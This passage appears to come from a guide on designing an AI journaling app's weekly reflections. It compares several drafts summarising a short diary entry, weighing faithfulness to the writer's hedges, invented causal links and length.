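This is safe but leaves out nearly the whole week. Deleting errors can't restore what the model never included, so the next draft starts again from the dated lines:

> On Monday you told your mother you'd come on Saturday. On Thursday you took Dan for a drink after he got the job, and you were fine about it. You didn't go to your mother's because the car was making a noise. On Sunday you ran 5k for the first time since spring.

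The events are now there, but "mostly" has gone, along with the fact that the writer had gone for the job too. The "because" is new. The writer recorded what they told their mother, which may not have been the reason they stayed away. Checking the hedges and connections separately gives a third draft:

> On Monday you told your mother you'd come on Saturday. On Thursday Dan got the job you went for. You took him for a drink and were fine about it, "mostly". On Saturday you didn't go to your mother's, and told her the car was making a noise, "which it was". On Sunday you ran 5k, for the first time since spring.

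Every claim has support, but the draft is ten words longer than the 52-word entry, and the writer learns nothing from it. It needs to add something, so the fourth draft tries pairs of readings:

> You said you were "mostly" fine about Dan getting the job you went for. Perhaps part of you minded, or you were just being exact. You'd also said you would go to your mother's, but you didn't. Perhaps you wanted the day to yourself, or the noise in the car worried you.

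The guesses are fair, but they take up half the text, and the writer probably knows why they stayed at home on Saturday. An observation about the wording, followed by a question, does more with less:

> You ran 5k on Sunday. You were fine about Dan getting the job you went for, "mostly". You'd said you would go to your mother's but didn't, and told her the car was making a noise, "which it was". Both times you added something at the end. Is there more to say?

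The reflection puts the run first so that the week doesn't seem to end in a recovery. It leaves out Dan's drink and the call about the house, and the writer can object if they mattered. It is no shorter than the entry, because eight brief sentences leave little to cut, but the same approach would save a lot of reading over a month of entries.

The model has added only the observation, which the writer can check at a glance. They may not have noticed that they qualified two sentences in one week. The model still had to judge which sentences to choose, and "which it was" could just be a joke. If the writer answers that there's nothing more to say, the app should save that answer and drop the subject.
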